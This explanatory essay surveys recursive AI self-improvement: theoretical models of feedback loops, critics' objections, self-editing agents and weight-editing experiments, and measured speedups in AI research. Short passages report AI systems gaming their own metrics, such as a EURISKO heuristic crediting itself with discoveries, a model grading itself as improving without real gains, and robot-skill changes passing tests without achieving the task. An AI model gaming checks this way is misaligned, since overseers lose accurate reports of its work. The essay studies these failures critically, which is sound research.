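Even a company with plenty of chips has to wait for each improvement to help produce the next. Ord calls this wait the generation time and argues that most models of an intelligence explosion leave it out.

If the first round of improvement takes six months and each later round takes half as long as the one before, the total never exceeds twelve months, so infinitely many rounds fit into a year. If every round takes six months, only two fit into a year, however much the AI improves.

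Ord proves that capabilities can reach infinity by a fixed date only if the rounds of self-improvement shorten fast enough. If the nth round takes six months divided by n, the first five rounds take 6, 3, 2, 1.5 and 1.2 months. The first hundred take about two and a half years and the first million about seven, but the total time grows without limit, so infinitely many rounds can't be completed by any date. The size of each gain hardly matters, provided that the gains add up without limit.

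Hardly anyone expects a real infinity, but this still reveals a kind of growth that the growth equation leaves out. Imagine a measure of ability that starts at 2 and squares itself every six months. It goes to 4, 16 and 256, and reaches 65,536 after two years. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor each time, but here the factor keeps rising, so this growth eventually overtakes any exponential. Yet the number is finite on every date. The growth equation assumes instantaneous feedback, so in it, growth that outruns every exponential always heads for infinity at a finite date. Ord thinks that when feedback takes time, such growth is much more likely to stay finite on every date.

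In practice, each kind of feedback loop seems to have a minimum duration. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades, improving the main training process takes months, and rewriting a scaffold can take seconds. AI could shorten all of these, but the fastest loops change only a small part of the system. A model that kept rewriting its own scaffold would probably soon run out of useful changes, because the model itself would stay the same.

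Ord therefore sketches an explosion in phases. Progress starts at the steady percentage rate of human researchers. It accelerates as AI takes over and shortens the rounds of improvement, then settles at a much higher steady rate once the rounds can't get any shorter. Eventually it levels off as it approaches some limit, perhaps of the hardware, the training data or neural networks themselves.

Limits on self-improvement are less reassuring than they sound, because even if AI research sped up only tenfold and then stopped accelerating, the world would have to absorb ten years of progress every year. Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times, which would be useful because outsiders mostly have to guess them. Measurements of how fast AI is improving cannot settle on their own whether self-improvement will run into limits, because an acceleration that lasts for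 a few rounds may not continue.

### Acceleration that ends by itself

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models self-improvement with a threshold like the one in Yudkowsky's nuclear chain reaction analogy. A small gain in AI's research ability grows from round to round if it adds more to future research than the growing difficulty of the remaining problems takes away. Burtsev calls the ratio of these two effects a reproduction number, and "recursive criticality" is the point at which it reaches 1.

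Only gains that reach the next model count towards self-improvement. Suppose AI produces ideas that could contribute twice as much as is needed to offset the growing difficulty of research, but the company tests and uses only 40 percent of them. The reproduction number is then 2 × 0.4, or 0.8, so each round of gains is smaller than the last. If better testing raises the share to 60 percent, the number becomes 1.2 and each round is larger than the last. A company could therefore cross the threshold of 1 by improving its organisation, even if its model were no more capable.

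In this model, hiring more people or spending more on compute speeds up progress but does not normally change the reproduction number, so rapid progress is weak evidence that AI is driving its own acceleration. The delay also limits growth, because with a reproduction number of 2, a small gain can at most double in each round. Beyond a certain point, only shorter rounds can make it grow faster.

As each research approach gets used up, the remaining problems become harder and the number falls below 1 again. Burtsev simulated this with different strengths of feedback. The simulations placed artificial general intelligence (AGI) halfway to the limit of current methods and superintelligence at 80 percent of the way. Without feedback, AGI arrived in 2050.

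| Feedback in the simulation | Years from today to AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 72 |
| Too weak to amplify itself | 21 | 53 |
| Amplifies itself briefly | 13 | 12 |
| Amplifies itself strongly for a time | 8 | 2.7 |
| Very strong | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Burtsev chose the feedback strengths to illustrate possibilities, so these figures are not forecasts. The starting date comes from surveys of experts, some several years old, and now looks late. Comparing the rows is more useful. Feedback too weak to ever amplify itself still brought superintelligence about 22 years closer, and a short burst that ended well before AGI cut the later wait by 60 years. Self-improvement that runs into limits could therefore still change history. A new scientific idea might also raise the limit and start another burst.

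Competing companies can also sustain gains together that none could sustain alone. Suppose each of two laboratories has a reproduction number of 0.7 from its own work and gets another 0.4 from the other's published methods and departing staff. The combined number is 1.1, so gains grow as they pass between the laboratories, although each laboratory's gains would fade if it worked alone. Assessing each company separately would miss this growth.

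Burtsev also considers the supply of computing power. In one illustration, superintelligence needs a hundred times as much compute as AGI, and the available compute grows by a little over a quarter each year. The increase would then take about 18 years, compared with less than four at the recent growth rate of 3.3-fold a year. Hardware could therefore delay a fast transition, but the length of the delay depends on whether the recent growth continues.

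### The strength of the whole loop

Compute and delay affect different parts of the same feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues offer a way to judge the whole loop by multiplying the elasticities along it. If one step has an elasticity below 1, another has to more than make up for it before the loop can accelerate by itself.

In their loop, more research effort makes the software more efficient, more efficient software produces more capable models, and more capable models add to the research effort. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's single score combining the results of many tests. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, for example.

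They set the first link at 1 because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. For the second, they use the past relation between compute and scores, which implies that one more point takes about 15 percent more efficiency. Nobody has measured the third link properly, so they work out how strong it would have to be. Each extra point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent to produce the efficiency needed for the next point. If switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made Anthropic's whole research effort 15 percent more productive, AI progress there could keep accelerating without more people or chips.

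Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is about 9 percent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when the evidence that AI sped up engineers was inconclusive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff said in a 2026 survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is roughly 9 percent per point. They think people probably overestimate how much AI helps them, in which case the true figure is lower, but they also think it is rising.

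That rise matters because 9 percent is an average. Suppose the first 12 points doubled productivity and the last four doubled it again. The average would still be 9 percent, but each of the last four points would have added about 19 percent, well above the threshold. No published data show whether anything like this happened.

The threshold could also move. Cunningham and colleagues list a higher estimate, in which software efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research inputs still tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, and the loop would already be strong enough. But research inputs may be growing faster too, which would push the threshold up. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding had risen a hundredfold in six months. The calculation is a good guide to what companies should measure, but it is too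 rough to show whether they have reached the threshold.

Even if AI passed the threshold, the acceleration might not last. AI may be good at improving only some of the software, such as the low-level code that keeps chips busy. If that code already uses half of a chip's capacity, perfecting it can at most double the speed. The evaluator METR tested AI agents on speeding up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, much sooner than the gains from paying human researchers did. Cunningham and colleagues compare the agents to apple pickers who soon clear the lowest branches.

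Data could be another bottleneck. Some researchers think that most of what looks like progress in algorithms comes from better training data. Filtering out poor text gives a gain only once, but developers can keep making new practice tasks for models, and AI could do much of that work. A shortage of data is therefore less certain to stop self-improvement than it once seemed, at least in subjects where a computer can mark the answers.

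### Better at research but not at everything

AI could improve itself rapidly and still disappoint at work that a computer cannot grade. The self-improvement loop that Cunningham and colleagues describe requires AI to get better only at the narrow capabilities used in AI research, but broader capabilities include work whose quality takes months or years to judge. During training, a computer can test within minutes whether new code runs faster, while it may take years to learn whether a head teacher's plan for a failing school was any good.

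Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. They expect quick progress in software, games and mathematics but slow progress in messier subjects. Ord makes a related point about METR's time horizon, which measures the length of the tasks an AI system can complete by how long they take humans. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, but it might still learn slowly or lack creativity.

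But progress in narrow areas could spread to others. An AI system working only to raise its test scores might discover how to learn from very few examples, or how to update its weights safely while in use. Either discovery would help in almost every job. The areas called narrow also include software, mathematics and the design of new materials, which already make up a large part of modern science and industry.

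### Intelligence and its surroundings

Some critics doubt the idea of self-improvement itself. François Chollet, who created the widely used AI programming tool Keras, argued in a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", that intelligence is always part of a larger system that includes a body, a culture and an environment. Children who grow up without human company, for instance, do not develop normal human abilities. He concluded that nobody can make a "brain in a jar" arbitrarily intelligent. He also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems.

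Yudkowsky answered Chollet in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He pointed out that the "all possible problems" covered by the "no free lunch" theorem include worlds without any patterns. One rule for a coin that may be biased estimates the chance of heads as the number of heads so far plus one, divided by the number of flips plus two. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it gives about 67 percent. The rule would be useless if past flips had nothing to do with future ones, but it works for a coin with any fixed bias. A person does even better, because a person would also notice if a coin strictly alternated between heads and tails. Our world is full of patterns, so some methods are more general than others, and the theorem sets no practical limit on AI.

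Chollet's argument that learning depends on a suitable environment is harder to dismiss. Yudkowsky's best example against it was AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go in three days and surpassed all human players without studying any of their games. This shows that AI does not always need human culture. But a computer can simulate Go perfectly, and nobody has such a simulation of a hospital or a parliament. Chollet was right about the environment, though his point is better evidence that progress will be uneven than that an intelligence explosion is impossible.

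Another part of his case has held up less well. In 2017 he could say that AI systems were "hyper specialized in extremely narrow tasks", such as playing Go or sorting images into categories. By 2026 a single language model could write software, prove theorems and run experiments.

### Whether anyone can make themselves smarter

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang raised a different doubt in his 2021 *New Yorker* essay, "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter". Olsen's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* describes the essay as examining the fear that programs will design better versions of themselves without end. Chiang observed that people, though intelligent, do not know how to make themselves smarter. A program as intelligent as a person might be equally unable to make itself smarter.

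One weakness of the comparison is that AI researchers routinely copy a model, change one detail and test which version does better, which people cannot do with their brains. The researchers often learn that a change works before they understand why. Events in 2026 have also weakened Chiang's objection considerably, because AI now writes most of the code at a company that builds AI, and METR estimated that AI's help has sped up progress there.

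Chiang also thought that human civilisation as a whole improves itself recursively, though individuals do not. *Until Its Time Comes*, a 2021 reply that disputes his conclusion, largely agrees with him about this. People built better tools, used them to build better ones and wrote down what they learned. This seems right, but it does not rule out an explosion. In Burtsev's example of two laboratories, neither could keep accelerating alone, but both could together. If improvement comes from many minds that build on each other's work, millions of AI researchers sharing their results might be very good at it.

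### Hardware and the real world

Peter Bentley's long experience with programs that improve themselves led him to argue that a self-improving system must also enhance its own training and hardware and test itself in the real world. He told Live Science that self-improving programs have existed for decades. In evolutionary computation, for example, a program makes many variations of a design, keeps the best and varies those again. Bentley thinks it is much harder for a system to do the research behind a more powerful successor without depending on human experts and machines that people built.

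Bentley's requirements are too strict as a definition. More efficient software runs on existing chips, so AI could improve a great deal before it had any control over hardware. Human engineers also test their products for a limited time, release them and fix what goes wrong, rather than testing them exhaustively. Bentley called the idea that AI will start generating better AI by itself "nonsense", which looks too strong now that AI has taken over some of the expert work he had in mind.

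His objection is still largely sound, though, as a prediction about what will slow the process down. AI can help to design chips, but people still have to build the factories and power stations. Testing matters even for software, because the makers of a model need to know whether it has become more capable or only better at passing their tests. According to Live Science, the Chinese researchers whose five-level scale prompted Bentley's comments acknowledge that self-improvement would be pointless if developing and testing each successor cost more than it was worth.

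### What the "self" is

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what is improving itself if people still build the hardware, choose the tests and judge the results. Salvaggio discusses a remark in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) that every improvement loop assumes some signal can replace human judgement. In mathematics or programming, the signal can be an automatic check of whether the answer is right. Much of the recent progress in AI comes from training models on tasks with such checks, but that doesn't mean the models have become good at deciding which questions are worth asking.

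Salvaggio also doubts that many copies of one model amount to a research community. Because the copies have the same training, they tend to choose similar tasks and to repeat and amplify each other's mistakes. An effective loop would need more variety, which Salvaggio considers difficult but not impossible.

The evidence for this comes from a study in the summer of 2026, in which researchers took questions from unpublished papers submitted to a leading AI conference. AI agents had to answer the questions without seeing the papers, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents could set up experiments, but they judged the outcomes badly. They made poor use of feedback and carried on with approaches that had clearly failed instead of starting again.

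This is a serious weakness for any loop without people in it, and knowing when to give up is a large part of research. But a company can add variety by using several different models, bringing in outside data and letting its agents learn from each other's results. It can also keep human researchers for the decisions that agents make badly. The essay *recursive self improvement is three different things* warns that improving the software around a model, even if the model itself doesn't change, could produce dangerous autonomous systems sooner than people expect, because the obstacles are mostly ordinary engineering.

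The events of 2026 have weakened Salvaggio's objection less than those of the other three critics, partly because it is so recent. METR's estimate of faster progress concerns a company where people still set the direction, so it is compatible with the claim that AI cannot yet manage without people. But it also suggests that AI can speed up progress while still relying on them. In that case, the company as a whole is improving itself, and its people will often be the slowest part.

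## What programs that rewrite themselves have achieved

Programs that rewrite parts of themselves have existed for more than forty years, so the arguments can be checked against their record. The important facts about each program are what it could change, what its makers kept fixed, how they scored success and whether the gains continued.

### EURISKO and architecture search

Around 1980 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built EURISKO, a program that used heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as looking at the extreme cases of any interesting idea. Lenat stored the heuristics in the same form as the ideas they worked on, so one heuristic could revise another, or even itself. In 1981 he had the program design a fleet for a national tournament of Traveller, a science-fiction war game. EURISKO ran simulated battles overnight, and in the mornings Lenat threw out whatever looked hopeless. Its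 unusual fleet of slow, heavily armed ships won. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, but EURISKO won again. Lenat gave himself about 60 percent of the credit and the program the rest.

After that the program stalled. One of its new heuristics earned a high rating by searching for valuable discoveries and adding its own name to the list of discoverers. The bigger problem was that few changes to its heuristics were useful. Lenat and John Seely Brown explained in 1984 that an earlier program of Lenat's had done well in mathematics because it wrote mathematical ideas as very short programs, and a small change to one of these often produced another meaningful idea. Heuristics were longer and more complicated, so a small change usually produced nonsense. Lenat decided that programs needed far more knowledge of the world before they could learn much by themselves, and he spent decades having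 people type common-sense facts into a database.

Automated search for network architectures came next. In 2016 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google used one neural network to propose layouts for another. Their system trained 12,800 of the proposed networks on small pictures, using 800 graphics chips, and used their scores to improve its proposals. The best layout was about as good as the best human designs of the time. But people had chosen the parts the layouts could use, and the proposing network never redesigned itself. Other researchers later found that picking at random from a good set of parts did nearly as well, which suggests that much of the credit belonged to the people who chose the parts. The Transformer was also designed by people rather than found by automated search.

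### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Language models largely removed the obstacle that stopped EURISKO, because a model that has read a great deal of code can often suggest a change that makes sense. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a coding agent that edits its own scaffold. They dropped the original Gödel machine's demand for a proof and tested each new version instead. A round goes like this:

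1. The search program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents that score well and have few offspring so far.
2. A reasoning model reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes a general improvement.
3. The parent makes the change in a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The child attempts ten programming tasks, and about fifty more if it does well enough.
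5. If the child still works and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The program rewrote itself over eighty rounds, which took about two weeks. The share of tasks it solved rose from 20 to 50 percent on SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs in open-source software, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages.

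The changes were ones a competent engineer might make. The first agent could only view or replace whole files, while its descendants could view chosen lines and replace a single phrase. Later agents also made several attempts at a task and had a model pick the best one. The weights of the underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed the same, as did the tests and the rules of the archive.

Making better use of a fixed model is still useful, and some of the gains carried over to other models. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original scaffold solved 19 percent of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5 percent. The gains carried over less evenly between kinds of task, and the agent that evolved on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score only from 20 to 24.5 percent.

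### Whether better agents made better changes

The Darwin Gödel Machine did better than two simpler versions. In one, the original agent did all the editing, and the best score on SWE-bench was 39 percent. In the other, there was no archive and each working child replaced its parent, and the best score was about 23 percent. The builders concluded that self-improvement was compounding, because an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at editing itself.

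*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) examined the machine's public logs and found that better agents did not make better edits. Out of 58 SWE-bench tasks, a typical edit fixed about seven and broke about six. The edits also seemed no more likely to fix the failures that prompted them than to fix other failures. Across 145 edits, the new agent solved the task that prompted the edit 8.3 percent of the time, compared with 11.6 percent for the other tasks its parent had failed.

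The score may have risen from 20 to 50 percent through selection, even if the edits were useless on average. If every edit were equally likely to add five points or take five away, a search that kept every version and built mostly on the best ones would still improve, much as a breeder can get faster horses without knowing how to make one. In a simulation of the run, with edits that were useless on average but varied as much as the real ones, the median best score was 51 percent. The simulation used measurements from the same run, so it shows only that selection could have been enough.

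Self-editing did help in one way, by raising the share of attempts that produced a working child. On SWE-bench, that share was 49 percent when agents edited themselves and 33 percent when the original agent edited all its descendants. The original agent's rate fell from 42 percent in the first half of the run to 23 percent in the second. Agents seem to have handled their own code better than the original agent handled code that had grown different from its own. This advantage can grow only so far, because the success rate can't exceed 100 percent.

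In another experiment, He had a small language model revise its own written instructions after seeing one of its mistakes. When the instructions were already sound, the revisions lowered its score by 19 points on average, often because it rewrote a line about the length and format of its answers. When He had planted bad rules in the instructions, the revisions raised its score by 5.4 points. Self-revision seems to work best when there is something obvious to fix, and the Darwin Gödel Machine had plenty to fix because it began with a deliberately simple agent that had two tools.

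Few researchers run the test that Han and colleagues call for, which compares an old improver with a new one from identical starting points. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* covers 90 studies whose authors describe their systems as recursively self-improving. Of these, 26 claim that the improver itself got better, but only four ran the test in full. In one of the four, on a system called MetaRSI, the original improver added 4.9 points and the updated one added 7.2, so an improver can get better at improving. Nobody has shown a long series of such gains, each larger than the last. Only 22 percent of the 90 studies checked the results of two or more complete runs, so some of the published gains may be due to luck.

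### The successors of 2026

Several groups have since built on the design. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a 2026 survey, describes the Huxley–Gödel Machine, which favours agents whose descendants do well, and Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while working on a task.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, gave the editing agent better evidence by showing it either two of its own failures side by side or another agent's attempt at a task it had failed. They started their machine and the Huxley–Gödel Machine from the same scaffold, with a small open model whose weights never changed, and allowed each 200 tests and 24 edits. On 60 Polyglot tasks, their machine raised the score from 50.8 to 93.2 percent, while the Huxley–Gödel Machine raised it to 77.9 percent. On a harder set of tasks that neither had practised on, the Mendel scaffold raised the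 score from 16.7 to 26.7 percent, while the Huxley scaffold lowered it to 13.3 percent.

These are large gains for so few edits. But the runs are expensive, so there were few repeats, and once an agent solves 93 percent of a test, its score has little room to rise, which makes it hard to tell whether the agent is still improving.

All these machines still follow a procedure for improvement that people wrote. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that can rewrite that procedure too. While working on paper reviews and simulated robot training, the agents added a lasting memory and a record of which changes had helped. The researchers then tried the evolved improvers on a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. In fifty rounds these improvers produced agents that scored 63 percent, while the original improver was still at zero.

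This is some of the best evidence that an ability to improve can carry over from one subject to another. The zero exaggerates the difference, however, because the first agent failed only because it gave its answers in the wrong format. When the researchers let the improvers keep changing too, for 200 rounds, the experienced ones reached 64 percent and those that started from scratch reached 61 percent, a gap that could easily be due to chance. In coding, hyperagents did about as well as the original Darwin Gödel Machine. The researchers do not claim to have shown self-accelerating improvement, and they kept the model, the tests and the rule for choosing parents fixed.

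*Organon* (2026) revises its search method while it works on a problem, usually for the first time after about four attempts. In seven runs, its original method never beat the program it was given, so all the progress in those runs came after the first revision. Some revisions seem to have ended long plateaus. On one problem, it went 41 attempts without a new record, until it began showing its workers the code of the strongest rival solutions. On another problem, nothing beat the record from attempt 24.

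Most builders keep only the tests fixed. Chen and colleagues describe a Red Queen Gödel Machine that evolves its tests along with its agents, so that the tests don't become too easy. But a program that influences its own scores can raise them without getting better, as one of EURISKO's heuristics did by crediting itself.

### Changing the weights

A scaffold can only make better use of the abilities a model already has. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (November 2026) reported an experiment that changed the model itself. The researchers gave an open model with 27 billion weights access to those weights, its graded answers and a way to run itself. The model identified why it was failing and changed some of the weights directly, without any training, and its accuracy on new problems rose by 6.6 points. In *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026), a model writes programs that edit its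 weights, and each accepted edit changes the model that writes the next one. An edit is accepted only if it passes a fixed outside test whose problems are hidden from the model.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang had found no evidence that a deployed model could inspect or control its own weights. These experiments are the first real evidence that a model can do so when researchers give it the means. They also come closer than any scaffold to the kind of self-improvement the original argument depends on, although the architecture stays the same. The gain of 6.6 points is modest. Scaffold changes that leave the weights alone have often gained far more, though the comparison is rough because the tests differ.

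An AI system can also change a model's weights by running the usual training. *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon system that spent several weeks training an open model of 30 billion weights to do well in a public contest of reasoning puzzles. In each of four rounds, eight agents trained their own versions. One repeated the standard recipe to show how much scores varied by chance, and the others tried changes to the data or the training method. A controlling agent then read the results and planned the next round.

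| Round | Score on the system's internal test | Score on the contest's public leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The best human entry had 0.87, and the system came eighth out of roughly 4,000 entries.

In the third round, the contest score barely moved, even though the agents had found out how to raise the internal score, mainly by training on the equation puzzles where the model looked weakest. The controlling agent then told the others to stop chasing the internal score. In the fourth round, that score fell and the contest score rose. Shi and colleagues regard this as a discovery about how to do the research. That is partly fair, but people had already told the agent, in its permanent instructions, to trust the leaderboard over the internal test.

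It is doubtful whether this counts as self-improvement, because every round began from the same model and the same code, which people had checked beforehand, and the improved model played no part in improving the next one. The successive gains were two, two, one and one points, which is too short a series to extrapolate. The controlling agent also consulted the leaderboard after each round, so the final score was not a wholly independent test. Shi and colleagues report only one campaign. Still, the system worked for weeks without help on training a model of this size, which a research team would otherwise have to do.

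### Searching for a better score

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, improves programs other than itself. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a programmer supplies instructions, starting code and an evaluator that scores each new version. Language models propose changes, the evaluator runs them, and the best working versions go into a database that the models use to propose further changes.

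Some of the programs AlphaEvolve improved help to train AI. According to Google DeepMind's announcement, which METR quotes, AlphaEvolve made one important piece of Gemini's training code 23 percent faster, which shortened Gemini's training by 1 percent. These figures imply that the code took up only about 5 percent of the training time, so AlphaEvolve would have had to improve other code to save more than that.

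Google DeepMind (2026) reported that AlphaEvolve had doubled the training speed of a large model at the payments company Klarna, cut unnecessary data writes in one of Google's databases by 20 percent, and contributed to the design of Google's next AI chips. These gains are useful, and a few of them make the next AlphaEvolve cheaper to build. But the company has published no evidence that each gain makes the next one easier to find.

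Anthropic runs a similar test on every new model. It gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

That is a remarkable increase, from about 1.6 doublings of speed to 5.7 in eleven months. But if one person can quadruple the program's speed in a working day, the program was very inefficient to begin with. A company's main training code has probably had most of its inefficiencies removed already, so the result doesn't mean that Anthropic now trains Claude 52 times as fast.

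Anthropic's other experiment, which was much more open-ended, tested whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Anthropic measured how well the weak model did alone and how well the strong model did after training on correct answers. It then scored each method by how much of the gap between those two results it closed. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. A team of Claude agents, which proposed the ideas, ran the experiments and shared what they found, closed 97 percent.

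The comparison is less lopsided than it sounds. The agents worked for a total of 800 hours, perhaps ten times as long as the two people, and used about $18,000 of computing. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. The agents may have found something that suits small models, or the particular score, better than it suits the underlying problem. Human researchers also often find that an idea fails at full scale, so this doesn't cancel the achievement, but somebody has to run the expensive full-scale test before anyone knows how useful the small-scale result is.

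### The public record

If AI is now good at making programs faster, public records for fast programs should be falling more quickly. METR looked for this in seven long-running series of records, with data up to about August 2026.

| Series | What counts as progress | Recent record |
|---|---|---|
| nanoGPT | Less time to train a small language model to a set standard | Regular gains since September 2025; AI gets credit for five of them, a small share of the total |
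| CIFAR-10 | Less time to train a program to recognise pictures | An AI system cut the 2.59-second record by about 23 percent |
| Stockfish | A chess program's strength on unchanged hardware | About 50 rating points a year since 2013; AI gets credit for one small speed-up |
| Gurobi | Speed of a commercial program for planning and scheduling problems | Gains of 13, 8.6, 13.1 and 0.6 percent in the four releases from 2022 to 2025 |
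| MIPLIB | Better answers to a public library of such problems | The largest waves came in late 2019 and early 2020 |
| Hutter Prize | A smaller compressed copy of a fixed piece of Wikipedia | No new record since October 2023 |
| Matrix multiplication | A lower proven limit on the work needed for very large tables of numbers | Six tiny improvements since 2010, all proved by people |

None of the seven shows a clear acceleration. METR found this puzzling, because Yuksekgonul and colleagues had reported in January 2026 that a simple model using very little computing power beat the best known results on all five optimisation problems they tried. Over the same period, METR found a sharp acceleration in the discovery of software flaws and probably some acceleration in mathematics. AI agents collected the data, and METR warns that the data probably still contain mistakes.

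METR offers four possible explanations. People may have spent much more on using AI to look for software flaws than on using it to speed up programs. Optimisation may be harder for language models, either inherently or because companies train them less for it. Companies may keep their best discoveries secret. Or poor data may be hiding a real acceleration.

AI companies could plausibly keep secret anything that makes AI cheaper to build. OpenAI has said that GPT-5.6 Sol ran a training job that made its text generation over 15 percent more efficient, and such gains don't appear in public contests. Anthropic limits how much its public Fable 5 model will help develop leading AI systems, so outsiders may have worse tools for this work than insiders. But secrecy hardly explains Stockfish, since no AI company gains much by hiding a better chess program.

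Low spending may explain why some of the series show less improvement. It is a poorer explanation for nanoGPT. The AI researcher Jerry Tworek has remarked on how many tokens people have used on it for so little result. The simplest reason, which METR doesn't list, may be that these programs are already very good. Training time in the nanoGPT contest had fallen about 700-fold since 2019. The code in Anthropic's test still had easy improvements left, while nanoGPT probably has few. If so, AI is much better at making easy improvements than at finding new ones after people have looked hard for years. Several of the series are also updated infrequently. Gurobi is released once a year, so a large improvement in 2026 would not show up yet.

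### Judgement without an automatic score

Every success so far depended on a number that a computer could calculate: tasks solved, seconds saved, or the share of a gap recovered. Much research has no such number. For example, someone has to decide which project is worth a month of work before knowing how it will turn out.

Anthropic has some small-scale evidence that models are getting better at choosing the next step in research. It found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and had models propose what to do next. A second Claude, which could see how the session ended, rated the model's choice above the human's 51 percent of the time for Opus 4.5 and 64 percent for Mythos Preview. The improvement between models is more informative than the comparison with humans, because Anthropic picked moments when the human had chosen badly. The Claude judging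 the choices may also be biased toward those made by another Claude.

Larger judgements are harder to test because somebody has to supply the right answers. In their experiments with hyperagents, Zhang and colleagues used the decisions of leading machine-learning conferences as the right answers. An agent read a paper and predicted whether the conference had accepted it. After a hundred rounds, the best agent from a typical run was right 71 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for a reviewing program that people had designed.

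The lead is uncertain because the plausible range for the evolved agents ran from 59 to 75 percent. Reviewers also differ in what they value, so an agent that matches their decisions may have learned their habits rather than good judgement. A finished paper also gives a judge much more information than a proposal for work nobody has done yet.

Anthropic says Claude is still much worse than people at choosing goals, and that it is unclear whether today's training methods and architectures can close the gap. It also suggests that models may eventually learn research judgement, as they learned to explain jokes. The comparison is encouraging but weak, because most people can tell at once whether an explanation of a joke is right, whereas it may take months to find out whether a research plan is good.

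A model could judge its own work instead, but that is risky in a self-improvement loop. Moser and colleagues showed theoretically that a score can rise at every step while true quality falls, and *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* cites two milder practical cases. In one study, a model acting as its own judge accepted more and more of its answers, but their accuracy on a hidden check stayed the same. In a robotics study, changes to the robot's skills kept passing their tests, but the robot never completed the task the changes were meant for.

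## How much AI is speeding up AI research

An AI system can do well in small experiments and still make little difference to the company that builds it. People often confuse three measures of that difference: how much of the work AI does, how much faster each person works, and how much faster the models improve.

Suppose AI writes nine tenths of a company's code. The engineers finish their work only three times as fast, because they still have to decide what to build and check the result. Most of their new ideas then wait for chips to test them on, so the company's models improve only 1.2 times as fast. Only this last figure can show that the feedback loop is accelerating, and it is not conclusive, because models also improve faster when a company buys more chips or happens to have a good idea.

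### The share of the work

By May 2026, Claude was writing over 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. Anthropic says the share was in the low single digits before it released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Its leaders have publicly given a figure of 90 percent or more, but that includes scripts and experimental code. The 80 percent figure understates the automated share of merged code, because programs other than Claude generated some of the rest.

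Research came later. By Anthropic's count, Claude led 1 percent of the company's research in March 2026 and 26 percent in August.

These shares show how much work people have delegated, not how much faster they finish it. A spreadsheet does nearly all the adding in an accounts office, but the accounts aren't finished a hundred times sooner. Who led a piece of research is also harder to determine than who wrote a line of code. When Anthropic tested Claude on moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, the judge usually preferred Claude's next step. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. Claude could therefore lead a quarter of the research and still make worse choices than researchers do when they choose well.

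### Output per person

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Output per engineer had been flat for the company's first four years. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code as well as suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026, when Claude began to work alone for longer. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code but not its quality.

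Some of the extra code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors to a thousandth of its former level. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. But no company would have spent four years of an engineer's time on those errors, so the fixes were worth less to Anthropic than four years of an engineer's usual work.

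Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used the eightfold increase in code to estimate how much more researchers get done. That increase is less than eightfold, because coding is only part of their job. Kwa still concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done, assuming that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

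A simple calculation shows how much such an estimate depends on the usefulness of the added code. Suppose a researcher's output equals the square root of the product of code and everything else, so that both count equally. With eight times as much code and no other change, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. If the new code is half as useful per line, the factor falls to √4, or 2. If it is a quarter as useful, the factor is only about 1.4. Language models often write more lines than a task needs, so the assumption about concise code matters a great deal.

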